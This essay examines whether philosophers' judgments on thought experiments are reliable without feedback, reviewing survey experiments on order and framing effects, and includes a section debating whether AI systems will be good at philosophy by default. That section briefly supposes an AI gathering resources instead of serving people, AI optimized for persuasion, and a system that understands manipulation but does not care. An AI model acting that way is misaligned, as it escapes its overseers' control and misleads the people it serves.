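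No available experiment can decide between these theories, but Bach thinks Millikan's has more of the virtues. It is unified, since one account covers livers, car headlights, beavers' warning slaps and, more controversially, beliefs. It also explains why a diseased heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning: the heart still has the function of pumping because its ancestors pumped. Cummins has more trouble explaining this, because the heart no longer contributes to circulation. Millikan's theory can also explain how beliefs misrepresent the world, since it counts this as a malfunction, whereas rival theories tend to need special adjustments or appeals to fictional objects.

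A supporter of Cummins could judge the two theories differently. Cummins's theory is simpler in one respect, because it does not require any facts about ancestry, and it fits the way physiologists can study what an organ does without knowing how it evolved. Millikan's theory also faces a well-known problem. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a conscious creature that behaves intelligently. The creature has no ancestors, so on her account its organs have no proper functions and its apparent beliefs are not about anything. Some philosophers see this as a serious failure, while others say that a theory of the mind does not need to cover such a creature. As Bach observes, they agree about what the theory implies but disagree about whether that counts against it. Anyone adding up the theory's explanatory successes has to take a side, and so has to rely on the kind of judgment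 for which philosophers lack feedback.

The signal is easier to see when a theory deteriorates. The standard analysis of knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. The woman with the stopped clock is a similar case, since her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she doesn't have knowledge. Philosophers added further conditions, and other philosophers found counterexamples to those. The Philosophers' Magazine describes how both the analyses and the counterexamples became more and more complicated. Timothy Williamson saw the increasingly contrived definitions as signs of a failing research programme. A philosopher could notice this trend from the armchair, but it took years to develop, and it does not settle whether knowledge has no definition or just a complicated one.

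On Bach's account, people learn from ordinary life that these qualities are worth trusting, because it supplies the outcomes that philosophy lacks. Everybody, he says, builds theories all the time, about how the mice are getting into the basement or how their children will turn out, and often finds out whether they were right. This gives people a sense of what accurate theories tend to be like, even if they cannot describe it. Philosophical training then acquaints them with the rival theories and problems in a particular area, where they can apply the same sense. Bach compares this to tennis, where training builds on hand-eye coordination that the player already has.

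This is an ingenious answer to the developmental challenge because it credits philosophers with a skill that did develop with feedback. But it relies heavily on that skill transferring to philosophy, and Weinberg and colleagues had already warned that experts often cannot transfer a skill even to a task that looks similar. A theory about mice and a theory about moral goodness do not look very similar. Novices also get feedback on everyday theories like the one about mice, so any advantage philosophers have over them must come mostly from specialised training, during which nobody learns whether a theory was correct.

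### Whether the virtues track truth

Bach assumes without argument that theoretical virtues indicate truth, and says philosophers will need a different defence if they don't. He does draw on Daniel Nolan's view that the history of science supports the virtues, with Copernicus as an example. Bueno and Shalkowski (2020), in *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, think the Copernicus example counts against this view.

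Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and used epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, to explain why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. It also agreed with Aristotle's physics, giving a unified account of the heavens and the Earth. Copernicus had no physics for a moving Earth and struggled to explain why a dropped stone lands at one's feet if the ground is moving. In 1543, someone choosing the more unified theory would have chosen Ptolemy's. A defender of virtues such as unity can reply that they favoured the right theory once Newton had supplied the physics. But that was nearly 150 years later, after astronomers had made many more observations.

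Bueno and Shalkowski also pose a dilemma. If people can tell that a theory is virtuous by examining it alone, then nothing guarantees that the world matches it. If they also have to investigate the world, the virtues cannot settle a choice between theories that the facts leave open. A virtue could still be a good sign of truth without guaranteeing it, as dark clouds are a good sign of rain. But people learned that dark clouds are a sign of rain by experiencing the rain that followed them.

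In *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, Brenner assumes that simpler scientific theories are more likely to be true, other things being equal. He argues that it would be arbitrary to deny this about metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like, unless the two subjects differ in some relevant way. He admits that he knows of no good argument for simplicity in science either, and suggests that it may be a basic assumption that people cannot give up without becoming sceptical about nearly everything. Critics point out that scientific theories are testable and metaphysical ones are not. Brenner does not think this difference is relevant, and he may be right that it doesn't affect whether simpler theories are more often true. But it does affect learning, because metaphysicians, unlike scientists, mostly can't find out when a preference for simplicity has misled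 them.

It is also hard to say which of two philosophical theories is simpler. David Lewis held that there are countless other worlds, as real as this one, which together include every way a world could be. This allowed him to explain possibility and necessity using fewer basic notions, but it required him to believe in a vast number of extra things. Lewis thought the trade was worthwhile, but there is no obvious way to check whether he was right. de Melo (2024), in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice*, argues that it is hard to find any objective measure of simplicity.

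Bach agrees that philosophers cannot state the rules they follow in judging such things. If they could, he says, someone could program a powerful and unbiased computer with them and resolve philosophical standoffs. (Paul Thagard's ECHO program, from 1989, was an attempt to compute how well explanations hang together.) Bach thinks the skill may be real but implicit, as many skills are. The neonatal nurses' skill was also implicit, and researchers could tell it was real because the infants did have infections.

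### Which philosophical tasks come with correction

In 2011 Timothy Williamson replied to Weinberg and colleagues with an argument about the burden of proof. He argued that Weinberg and colleagues accept that training makes philosophers better at informal argument, and have no evidence that it works less well for thought experiments. He concluded that they have no grounds for being more sceptical about thought experiments than about informal argument.

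But students learn these two things differently. Suppose a student argues that if the universe had a designer, it would be orderly, and that since it is orderly, it had a designer. A teacher can expose the mistake in a minute with a parallel argument. If it had rained, the street would be wet, and the street is wet, so it must have rained. But the street could be wet because a cleaning truck has just gone past. No teacher can do the same for a student's verdict on the stopped clock. This is a reason to be less confident in philosophers' verdicts on cases than in their logic, though it does not prove that they judge cases badly.

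Nado notes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate about philosophical expertise has concerned the burden of proof. More argument about that burden seems unlikely to help. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong considers rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, the degree of belief in it, or consequences, and finds that they all fail.

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, want both sides to gather evidence about one philosophical practice at a time. They point out that different verdicts seem to come from different mental processes, which go wrong in different ways. Verdicts about what someone knows seem to come from the everyday ability to work out what other people are thinking, and people using that ability tend to forget that others lack information they have themselves. Verdicts about pushing a man in front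 of a runaway trolley to save five others seem to come partly from emotion. A habit that protects a philosopher from one of these kinds of error may not protect against the other.

Philosophers usually treat the verdict on a thought experiment as evidence for or against a theory. Sometimes they use a thought experiment to pose a puzzle, such as the ship of Theseus, which seems both the same ship and a different one after all its parts are replaced during a voyage. They may also ask why a case produces the verdict it does, and Egler and Ross think this can uncover a bias.

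Their example is J. L. Austin's treatment of the argument from illusion. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water. A. J. Ayer and others argued that since the stick is not bent, the viewer must be directly aware of something else, which they called a sense-datum. Austin noticed that saying a thing "seems" or "appears" a certain way normally suggests that the viewer is inclined to believe it is that way. About half a century later, Eugen Fischer and colleagues found experimentally that people draw this inference even when the context should prevent it. They also found that people draw it from "looks", which Austin had not thought. Readers of the stick example therefore feel that the viewer has a false belief about the stick, which makes it natural to conclude that the viewer is not really aware of the stick at all.

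Austin seems to have been right about the source of the confusion, and his skill with language protected him from a mistake. But psychological experiments confirmed his diagnosis only long after his death, so he could not have learned from them. Ayer was also highly trained, as were Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad, who gave similar versions of the argument. And one success, which Egler and Ross selected as an illustration, doesn't show how often philosophers' diagnoses of this kind are correct.

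Elijah Chudnoff, who wrote *Forming Impressions*, thinks that improving intuitions is part of ordinary philosophical method. Philosophers draw distinctions, propose analogies and clarify meanings, which changes what seems obvious to them. The first lecture of Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* prepares readers for a thought experiment in the second, but people who answer surveys about it don't have that preparation. A commenter objected that nothing shows that these changes bring intuitions closer to the truth. Chudnoff replied that it may be enough to know in general that drawing distinctions often helps. That is plausible for muddles, where a person can see afterwards what went wrong. It is harder to see how anyone would know that drawing distinctions helps with verdicts that remain in dispute after everyone has understood the question.

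The table lists some common philosophical tasks, roughly from the best correction to the worst.

| Task | What can reveal a mistake | How quickly and clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | a proof, or a parallel argument with true premises and a false conclusion | within minutes, and clearly |
| Working out what a theory implies about a case | someone else repeating the steps | quickly, if the theory is precise |
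| Reporting what a philosopher wrote | the text | quickly for the words, less clearly for the meaning |
| Saying how people ordinarily use a word | surveys and experiments on language | slowly, but fairly clearly |
| Testing a definition with a counterexample | a conflict between the definition and the verdict | quickly, but with no sign of which one is wrong |
| Comparing theories for simplicity or unity | setting them side by side | clearly only when one is far ahead |
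| Judging a case, or choosing which premise to reject | no independent check | never |

Most philosophical arguments combine several of these tasks. When a philosopher argues against negative utilitarianism with the case of the bomb and the button, a colleague can quickly check that the theory forbids pressing the button, but not that pressing it is permissible. A philosopher could therefore receive thousands of corrections about what theories imply without receiving any about the verdicts used to test those theories.

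## The dispute over whether AI systems will be good at philosophy by default

A developer who wants to train an AI system in philosophy has the same problem, since nobody can supply an answer key for those verdicts. Some people expect this to leave AI systems much worse at philosophy than at subjects where answers can be checked. Others think a system with enough general intelligence will be good at philosophy even if nobody trains it for that. The two sides have argued mostly in blog posts and forum threads, and both say they are very uncertain.

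### Why philosophy might lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has warned for years that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, perhaps after a round or two of corrections, but a philosophical debate may never reach a point where it is sure to be over. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its output as often as it likes. Even if the computer eventually prints the right answer and never changes it, someone watching cannot know that no further revision is coming.

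Dai thinks that people understand metaphilosophy, the study of what people are doing or should be doing when they do philosophy, much less well than they understand the nature of mathematics or science. Logic and set theory define what counts as a mathematical proof. For science, he points to Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for making predictions from data. The rule weights every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, so the shortest programs count most. No computer can carry this out exactly, but it is a fairly precise account of ideal inference from evidence. In a 2026 exchange, Dai wrote that both formalizations are far from perfect but that philosophy has nothing even remotely like them.

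This matters for AI because it is hard to train a system to do something that nobody can specify. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. A developer might train a model to imitate how philosophers evaluate arguments, then have a computer search for the arguments the model rates highest. Dai gives this some chance of working well. But there is little data on how philosophers come up with new ideas, and the gradual changes happen in their heads, so no training procedure has access to them. Nobody would know whether the model would reach the same conclusions as the philosophers would have. Theodore Bach is far more confident than Dai in philosophers' skill, but he agrees that they cannot state the rules they follow.

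In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy to pictures of hands. At the time, image generators could produce convincing landscapes but often gave people six fingers or two thumbs. Hands take many poses, are often partly hidden, and are too small in most photographs for a model to learn much from them. Dai thought philosophy had similar problems. There is little good philosophical writing to train on, a lot of unhelpful text is labelled "philosophy", and all of it makes up a small share of the training data. But he did not expect hands to stay difficult, because developers have advantages with hands that they lack with philosophy: almost anyone can spot a badly drawn hand, the anatomy is well understood, and developers can always take more photographs.

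Dai later added that generated hands had become a lot better. This fits his argument, which implied that people would fix a problem they could easily see. Improvement by AI systems at something nobody could judge would challenge his argument more, but it is hard to know what evidence of that would look like.

One commenter asked why models would not learn philosophy from the existing literature and from human ratings of their answers. The commenter also thought that people would notice if an AI system was bad at philosophy and would not rely on it, just as they would not use an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied with a list of dangers, including that developers will optimize AI systems for persuasion and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments. In another discussion of the post, he worried that systems might seem to improve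 at philosophy without really doing so, and that once people trusted them, it could be hard to talk them out of it. More recently, Dai has suggested that AI could slow philosophy down if systems improve faster at making bad ideas convincing than at finding good ones. How serious this danger is depends partly on how well people can tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, which researchers can test.

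Dai points out that the number of arguments, objections and replies grows exponentially, which makes it hard for AI to help by writing them all out. If each argument had three replies, the tenth round alone would contain about 59,000. Someone also has to judge which lines of argument are worth pursuing, and philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem already disagree about what follows from it.

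Commercial incentives could make the lag worse. Dai suggested, in a discussion of his *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), that developers might neglect philosophy because customers will pay more for technical ability. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, guessed that AI might instead reduce the lag. He reasoned that some animals can make a little technological progress but none can make philosophical progress, so humans may be only just capable of philosophy, which would leave more room for improvement there. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

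Safety training could also keep AI systems from becoming good at philosophy. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a system that reasons well about ethics should be very uncertain about it, and might therefore prefer to gather resources until it knows more instead of simply serving people. Training the system not to reach such conclusions could suppress or distort the reasoning that led to them.

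Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai in 2026 about whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. His written arguments support a weaker claim. He told the commenter on the hands post that he was pretty uncertain about many of these questions, which left a lot of room for risk. He has also said that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy much more than science, because scientists may have to wait for experimental results.

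### Why it might keep up

That last thought is one of the main reasons for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay by Bentham's Bulldog. Its publisher, Forethought, identifies him as Matthew Adelstein, a visiting scholar there. He thinks there is maybe a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. That figure covers any method at any date, but on whether the ability will arrive by default, he writes, "I could see things going either way." He is more confident that AI systems will get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't reach them.

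Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. He expects that AI systems could become at least somewhat better than the best human philosophers at skills such as raising objections and stating claims precisely. But the best human philosophers disagree widely on the hardest questions, and he expects that such systems would too.

Philosophy needs no laboratory, so many AI systems could work on it without waiting for physical experiments. One example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. An experiment would not settle the disagreement, because both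 sides already accept that people who take one box leave richer on average. A participant in the 2026 exchange explained that some defenders of taking both boxes think a fully predictable choice is not free.

So a million AI systems could work on Newcomb's problem without waiting for anything in the physical world, but they would also get no correction from it. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. If AI systems share this weakness, working faster will mainly lead them to wrong conclusions sooner.

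Bentham's Bulldog also expects advanced AI systems to supply an enormous amount of intellectual labour, some of which could go into designing better ways to train AI for philosophy. Existing proposals include having AI systems grade their successors, and Carl Shulman's idea of finding the ways of reasoning that do best on checkable problems and trusting them on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that designing a good method might require already being able to answer questions that nobody can verify. This is a serious concession, since anyone choosing between two training methods needs some way to tell which produces better philosophy.

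Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a fairly normal discipline suggests another reason for hope. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other, AI that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy. The post's writer thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right. Dai replied by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its methods so much less well and make slower progress in it. Williamson's view could also be correct without helping much. Philosophy might resemble mathematics in nearly every respect but lack proofs that settle disputes, and that difference would matter most to a developer.

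Clay and Ontiveros, in *Metaphilosophy*, think AI will probably increase philosophical progress significantly and could affect the field as much as writing did. But they argue that philosophers have an obligation to help develop AI for philosophy, so they are not relying on AI to become good at it unaided.

### What evolution can show

The most important argument for competence by default compares AI training with evolution. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody had more children because they solved Newcomb's problem. Evolution made people intelligent because intelligence helped them reproduce, yet some people now know things about philosophy. So it seems that general intelligence can be enough to reach philosophical truths, even if the process that produced it never rewarded reaching them. An AI system might do the same, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks developers have an advantage over evolution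 because they can aim for philosophical competence more directly.

The argument depends on people having this knowledge. Some of his examples are hard to dispute, although nobody can check them. Stars do not cease to exist when they recede beyond the visible universe, and no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. People presumably know these things from experience with stars and bedrooms. The examples show that beliefs nobody can check can still be reliable if they come from reasoning that has worked elsewhere. He also claims to know that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. This example supports his argument better, because no observation could distinguish between the two possibilities.

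His other examples, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem, are much more controversial. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some philosophers answer one half, because the coin is fair. Others answer one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Bentham's Bulldog says he knows the answer is one third. A commenter on the Williamson post thinks people who insist on one third end up believing absurd things.

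He invites readers who disagree to substitute an example of their own. But someone who answers one half could substitute that answer just as confidently. One of them may well be right, but so will one of two people who call a coin toss differently. To count this as knowledge, we would need a reason to think that philosophers reach such answers by a method better than guessing, and the developmental challenge is an argument that they probably don't. So for disputed philosophical questions, the evolution argument assumes what it needs to prove.

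Other philosophers also start from the fact that evolution did not select for true philosophical beliefs, but draw the opposite conclusion. Parents would probably feel that they ought to care for their own children whether or not it was true, because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. The feeling is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments make it difficult even to state the problem of aligning AI with the right values. Both sides accept the same fact about evolution, so it cannot by itself favour either one.

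A defender of human moral knowledge could say that people have some insight into moral truths because these are truths about what people would value under ideal conditions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would not explain knowledge about God or the nature of time, and that if it is true of morality, AI systems could learn moral truths by studying people. That seems right, but nobody can observe what people would value after centuries of careful reflection.

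Even if humans have a lot of philosophical knowledge, developers may not be able to train for it more directly than evolution selected for it. They can reward a system only for what they can recognize. If they can recognize only which arguments people like, training a system specifically for philosophy might make it worse at philosophy than it would be with general intelligence alone.

His comparison between AI systems and humans is easier to defend because it does not require humans to know much. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it, and an AI system might avoid that mistake. But if human philosophical judgment is poor, an AI system could have better judgment than humans and still judge poorly.

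Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, takes a position between the two sides. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects that sufficiently advanced AI will eventually be capable of good philosophy, largely because a system better than humans at everything will, by definition, be better at philosophy. This leaves open how long systems might be superhuman at engineering before they are any good at ethics. He thinks it will be harder to get systems to use their philosophical ability in ways people would endorse. For example, a superintelligent system would know how humans would apply their idea of manipulation to a strange new case, but it might not care.

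Carlsmith agrees with Dai that feedback is a special problem in philosophy, because people who make long-range forecasts can at least practise on shorter ones. He also suspects that the right way to do ethics may be partly specific to humans, and that teaching it to an AI would therefore be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. If so, human approval would be a much better training signal than it would be for a subject whose facts don't depend on what humans think. But developers would still have to decide which humans to ask, and a commenter on the hands post points out that analytic philosophers and followers of Jacques Derrida consider each other's work bad philosophy.

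### The questions in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on questions that researchers can investigate without first solving any philosophical problem. Critics and defenders of human philosophers also disagree about several of these questions.

1. Do trained philosophers judge thought experiments more accurately, or at least more consistently, than other people? If they do, skill can develop without outcome feedback, and the evolution argument becomes more plausible.
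2. Does studying philosophy improve people's reasoning, or do people who already reason well choose to study it?
3. When philosophers come to agree, or an argument survives years of objections, is that evidence of truth? Without answer keys, developers may have to rely on signals like these.
4. Can anyone measure how much confidence a person or a model deserves on questions that never resolve?
5. Do language models that learn to continue philosophical texts acquire the reasoning in them, or mainly the opinions and the style?
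6. Can experts distinguish good arguments from persuasive ones reliably enough for a model to learn from their ratings, and does it help them to hear two systems argue opposite sides?
7. Does skill at problems with checkable answers carry over to problems without them? Competence by default would require a good deal of this, and Dai doubts that methods that work for science will happen to work equally well for philosophy.

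## Whether philosophers judge thought experiments better than other people

To test whether training improves judgments about cases, experimenters have given philosophers and other people the same thought experiments while varying something that should not affect the answer. Nearly all of these experiments measure only whether philosophers' answers are more stable, meaning that they vary less. More stable answers are not necessarily more accurate, but if a question has a right answer, someone who answers it differently after an irrelevant change must have been wrong at least once.

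### One order effect in detail

Many of the experiments use trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Many people think the bystander may divert the trolley but may not push the man. Philosophers disagree about what could justify treating the cases differently, but the order in which a person reads them is presumably irrelevant.

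Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked philosophers, academics in other subjects and people outside universities to rate how good or bad two acts were. The table shows the share of each group that gave both acts the same rating.

| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
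| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a doctorate who work on ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

If order had no influence, the two percentages in each row would be equal apart from chance. The gap among philosophers suggests that at least 19% of them would have answered differently if they had read the stories in the other order. The true share could be higher, because people swayed in opposite directions cancel each other out. The ethicists' gap is the widest, but there were only 91 ethicists, and the differences between the groups' gaps could easily be due to chance. The experimenters found similar effects with other pairs of cases, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

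The effect seems to arise because verdicts on Switch are weaker than verdicts on Push, so people who have just condemned the push tend to become harsher about the switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action on a scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad and 7 meant extremely bad. Turning the switch averaged 3.2 when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. They condemned pushing in either order, with an average of 5.5 when they read it first and 5.2 when they read it second.

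In the 2012 experiment, order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted, but this effect did not appear in 2015. It would be a serious problem, since philosophers would be basing theories on the order in which they happened to read the cases. The principle tested was a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death to rescue others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of the rescue. In 2012, about 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first, compared with 46% after reading Push first. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%.

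The 2015 experiment did find another influence on philosophers' principles. Some participants read a case in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, instead of the one in which the bystander pushes him. Of the philosophers who read about the trapdoor, 32% later said it was morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who read about the push. The evidence that irrelevant details affect philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that such details affect their verdicts on cases.

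### Familiar cases and settled opinions

A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years presumably already has an answer and could repeat it in a survey. Rini points out in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the order of the cases would then make no difference, even if philosophers had no special skill. Yet order did affect some of them. Perhaps they were not really experts, or they answered too carelessly to notice that they knew the cases. Or perhaps they had never made up their minds, and chose an answer because the survey required one. In another survey, which allowed vaguer answers, only about 48% of philosophers simply accepted or rejected turning the switch.

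None of these explanations would give much reason to doubt the verdicts philosophers use in their work. Rini thinks the results threaten the expertise defence only if philosophers waver on verdicts they regard as settled. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Jennifer Wright found in 2010 that when lay people were confident in a judgment, the order of the cases was less likely to change it.

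Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 experiment partly in response to this worry. They asked participants whether they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, whether they were experts on them, and whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Of the philosophers, 77% said they knew both, 40% claimed a stable opinion and 20% claimed expertise. Order effects were no smaller in any of these groups. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

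A draft of the paper, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, also looks at philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion. They shifted by 14 points, compared with 16 for the rest, but there were only 73 of them. This answers much of Rini's objection, but not all of it, because someone can have a stable opinion about the trolley problem in general without being confident in a particular rating, and nobody rated the same case twice. Rini would prefer to question the same philosophers twice, record how confident they are, and let them say they have no settled view.

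Telling people to think harder did not help either. Half the participants in the 2015 study were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the other participants. They were less likely to rate the two acts the same, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. However, 98 seconds is short compared with the years philosophers can spend on a problem.

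### Lives saved and lives lost

The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so both programmes save 200 people on average. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths, with "600 die" in place of "200 saved".

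When the choice they read first was about deaths, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect were no less susceptible to it.

A possible defence is that the wording changes the meaning. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which could make switching programmes reasonable. But participants then considered a second disaster with the opposite wording, and if Mandel were right, the wording should have mattered just as much there. According to the draft, it hardly mattered, with 60% taking the gamble when reading about deaths and 56% when reading about lives saved, apparently because their first answer influenced their second.

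### Mixed results with other cases

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether people's moral judgments depend on who performs the act. They used a story by Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but their captain offers to release the rest if a visitor will kill one of them. For some participants the visitor was "you", and for others he was "Jim". Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said "you" were morally obliged to shoot and 53% said Jim was. Among 62 philosophers at a conference, the difference was reversed, with 36% for "you" and 9% for Jim. In a second experiment, 49 philosophers judged the Switch case. 89% said it was permissible for "you" to turn the switch, but only 64% said it was permissible for a man called John.

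The samples were small. If half the philosophers read each version of Williams's story, about eight people account for the whole difference. Horvath and Wiegmann later ran a larger experiment and found no reliable difference of this kind among either moral philosophers or lay people. Their paper, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, also mentions another failure to reproduce the result. It is probably best to leave the finding out of the case against philosophers.

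Horvath and Wiegmann registered their plan in advance and tested four other effects in the same experiment. In one story, Carl can make a loud noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some people read that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" the five swimmers being saved, and others read the same sentence ending with the fisherman being killed. The wording clearly influenced lay people, but the experiment did not detect an influence on moral philosophers. Whether a disaster was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost influenced both groups. Across all five effects, philosophers shifted somewhat less than lay people, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

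Horvath and Wiegmann think the shark story shows a real advantage for philosophers. They may be right, but an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ. They also accepted, in reply to a reader, that the result would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of effects they had tested. They think the most that defenders could eventually claim is that philosophers resist certain distortions in certain circumstances, and nobody could work out which distortions those are by reflection alone.

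What ethicists read first can change their judgments a lot. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, describes an experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer in which 32% of ethicists accepted pushing the man if they read that case first, and 55% did if they first read a complicated case with six options. One option was to push one person and another was to drop two. Kauppinen suspects that dropping two people made pushing one look good by comparison, much as an overpriced item on a menu can make the next one seem reasonable.

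### Judging a case without the argument around it

Kauppinen nevertheless thinks that philosophers are skilled at thought experiments and that surveys prevent them from using that skill. Judith Thomson discussed Switch while asking whether doing harm is always wrong, even when letting harm happen is permissible. Her readers know what the case is meant to test and can compare it with other cases, but people filling in a survey see only the story. They also have no professional reputation at stake, and Kauppinen admits that he would be inclined to rush through the survey. He adds that the trolley surveys asked how bad the acts were, whereas philosophers want to know whether the acts are permissible. These questions differ because someone might think that both acts are wrong but that one is worse.

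He also has a more charitable explanation of the order effect. In Switch, there is a real reason to turn the trolley, since this saves more people, and a real reason not to, since it harms someone against his will. Reading Push first makes the harm more noticeable, and people then give it too much weight. Philosophers can correct for this by comparing a case with many others and by distrusting their weaker intuitions. Jeff McMahan, for example, considered whether a pedestrian may kill a careful driver who is about to hit him in a freak accident. The verdict suited McMahan's theory, but he gave it little weight because most people's intuitions about the case are weak.

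This explanation fits the trolley figures, in which the strong verdict on pushing barely moved. It is less reassuring about the disaster programmes, where a change of wording shifted philosophers' answers by 47 points without adding or removing any reason. The point about context is also hard to test. Kauppinen is not convinced that expertise with cases can be tested except by judging other people's judgments oneself, or perhaps by peer review. He also accepts Rini's point that philosophers in the middle of an argument often have a view to protect. An experimenter could at least give philosophers the surrounding debate along with the cases and see whether the order effect shrinks.

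### Whether anyone has measured accuracy

Bach's example of the chess masters showed that experts can be easy to distract and still be far better than novices. The same could be true of philosophers. But we know that chess masters are better because of the games they have won, and experiments that vary the order and wording of cases cannot show whether philosophers' verdicts or other people's are right.

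In the disaster case, whether philosophers come out more accurate than other academics depends on which programme is the better choice. If it is the gamble, philosophers were right 79% of the time with one wording and 32% with the other, an average of 55.5%, while the other academics averaged 63%. If it is the safe programme, philosophers averaged 44.5% and the others 37%. The wording affected both groups by similar amounts. There may also be no better choice, since the programmes save the same number of people on average. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from clear how anyone could show that philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable, because most of the methods philosophers favour for checking moral claims rely on moral intuitions.

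Someone's judgments can also be stable but wrong. In 2011 Schulz, Cokely and Feltz asked German participants whether people could have free will and moral responsibility if determinism were true. The participants also completed a personality questionnaire and a quiz on the free will debate. People who knew more were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will. But warmer, more outgoing people were more likely to think the two are compatible, even after the researchers allowed for knowledge. This personality trait accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

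The sample was small, and a quiz tests knowledge of a debate rather than skill at judging cases. Rini also notes that personality is a less obvious distortion than the order in which cases are presented. A warm person may give the same answer every time, so the result is not evidence that judgments are unstable. It suggests that two well-informed philosophers may disagree partly because of temperament. If so, at least one of them is wrong for a reason that more study may not remove.

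Accuracy is easier to check when the question is about language. In the sentence "Jack sees the problems behind him", "sees" means "knows about", but the word normally suggests that the problems are in front of Jack's eyes. A reader who cannot ignore this suggestion will find the sentence odder than it is. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports on research by Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot into such misleading inferences. They found that professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that did not fit the context. But when a word was used in a less common sense, its usual sense misled philosophers as much as undergraduates, and the philosophers' judgments were not appreciably more accurate.

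This experiment comes closer to measuring accuracy than the moral experiments do, since there is a fact about what an ordinary sentence means. The result is also some evidence against the idea that philosophers judge cases better because they handle concepts better. The philosophers had some of the extra skill that defenders attribute to them, but it hardly improved their answers. The experiment does not show whether they are better at deciding what someone knows or what is permissible, because those judgments depend on more than understanding the wording.

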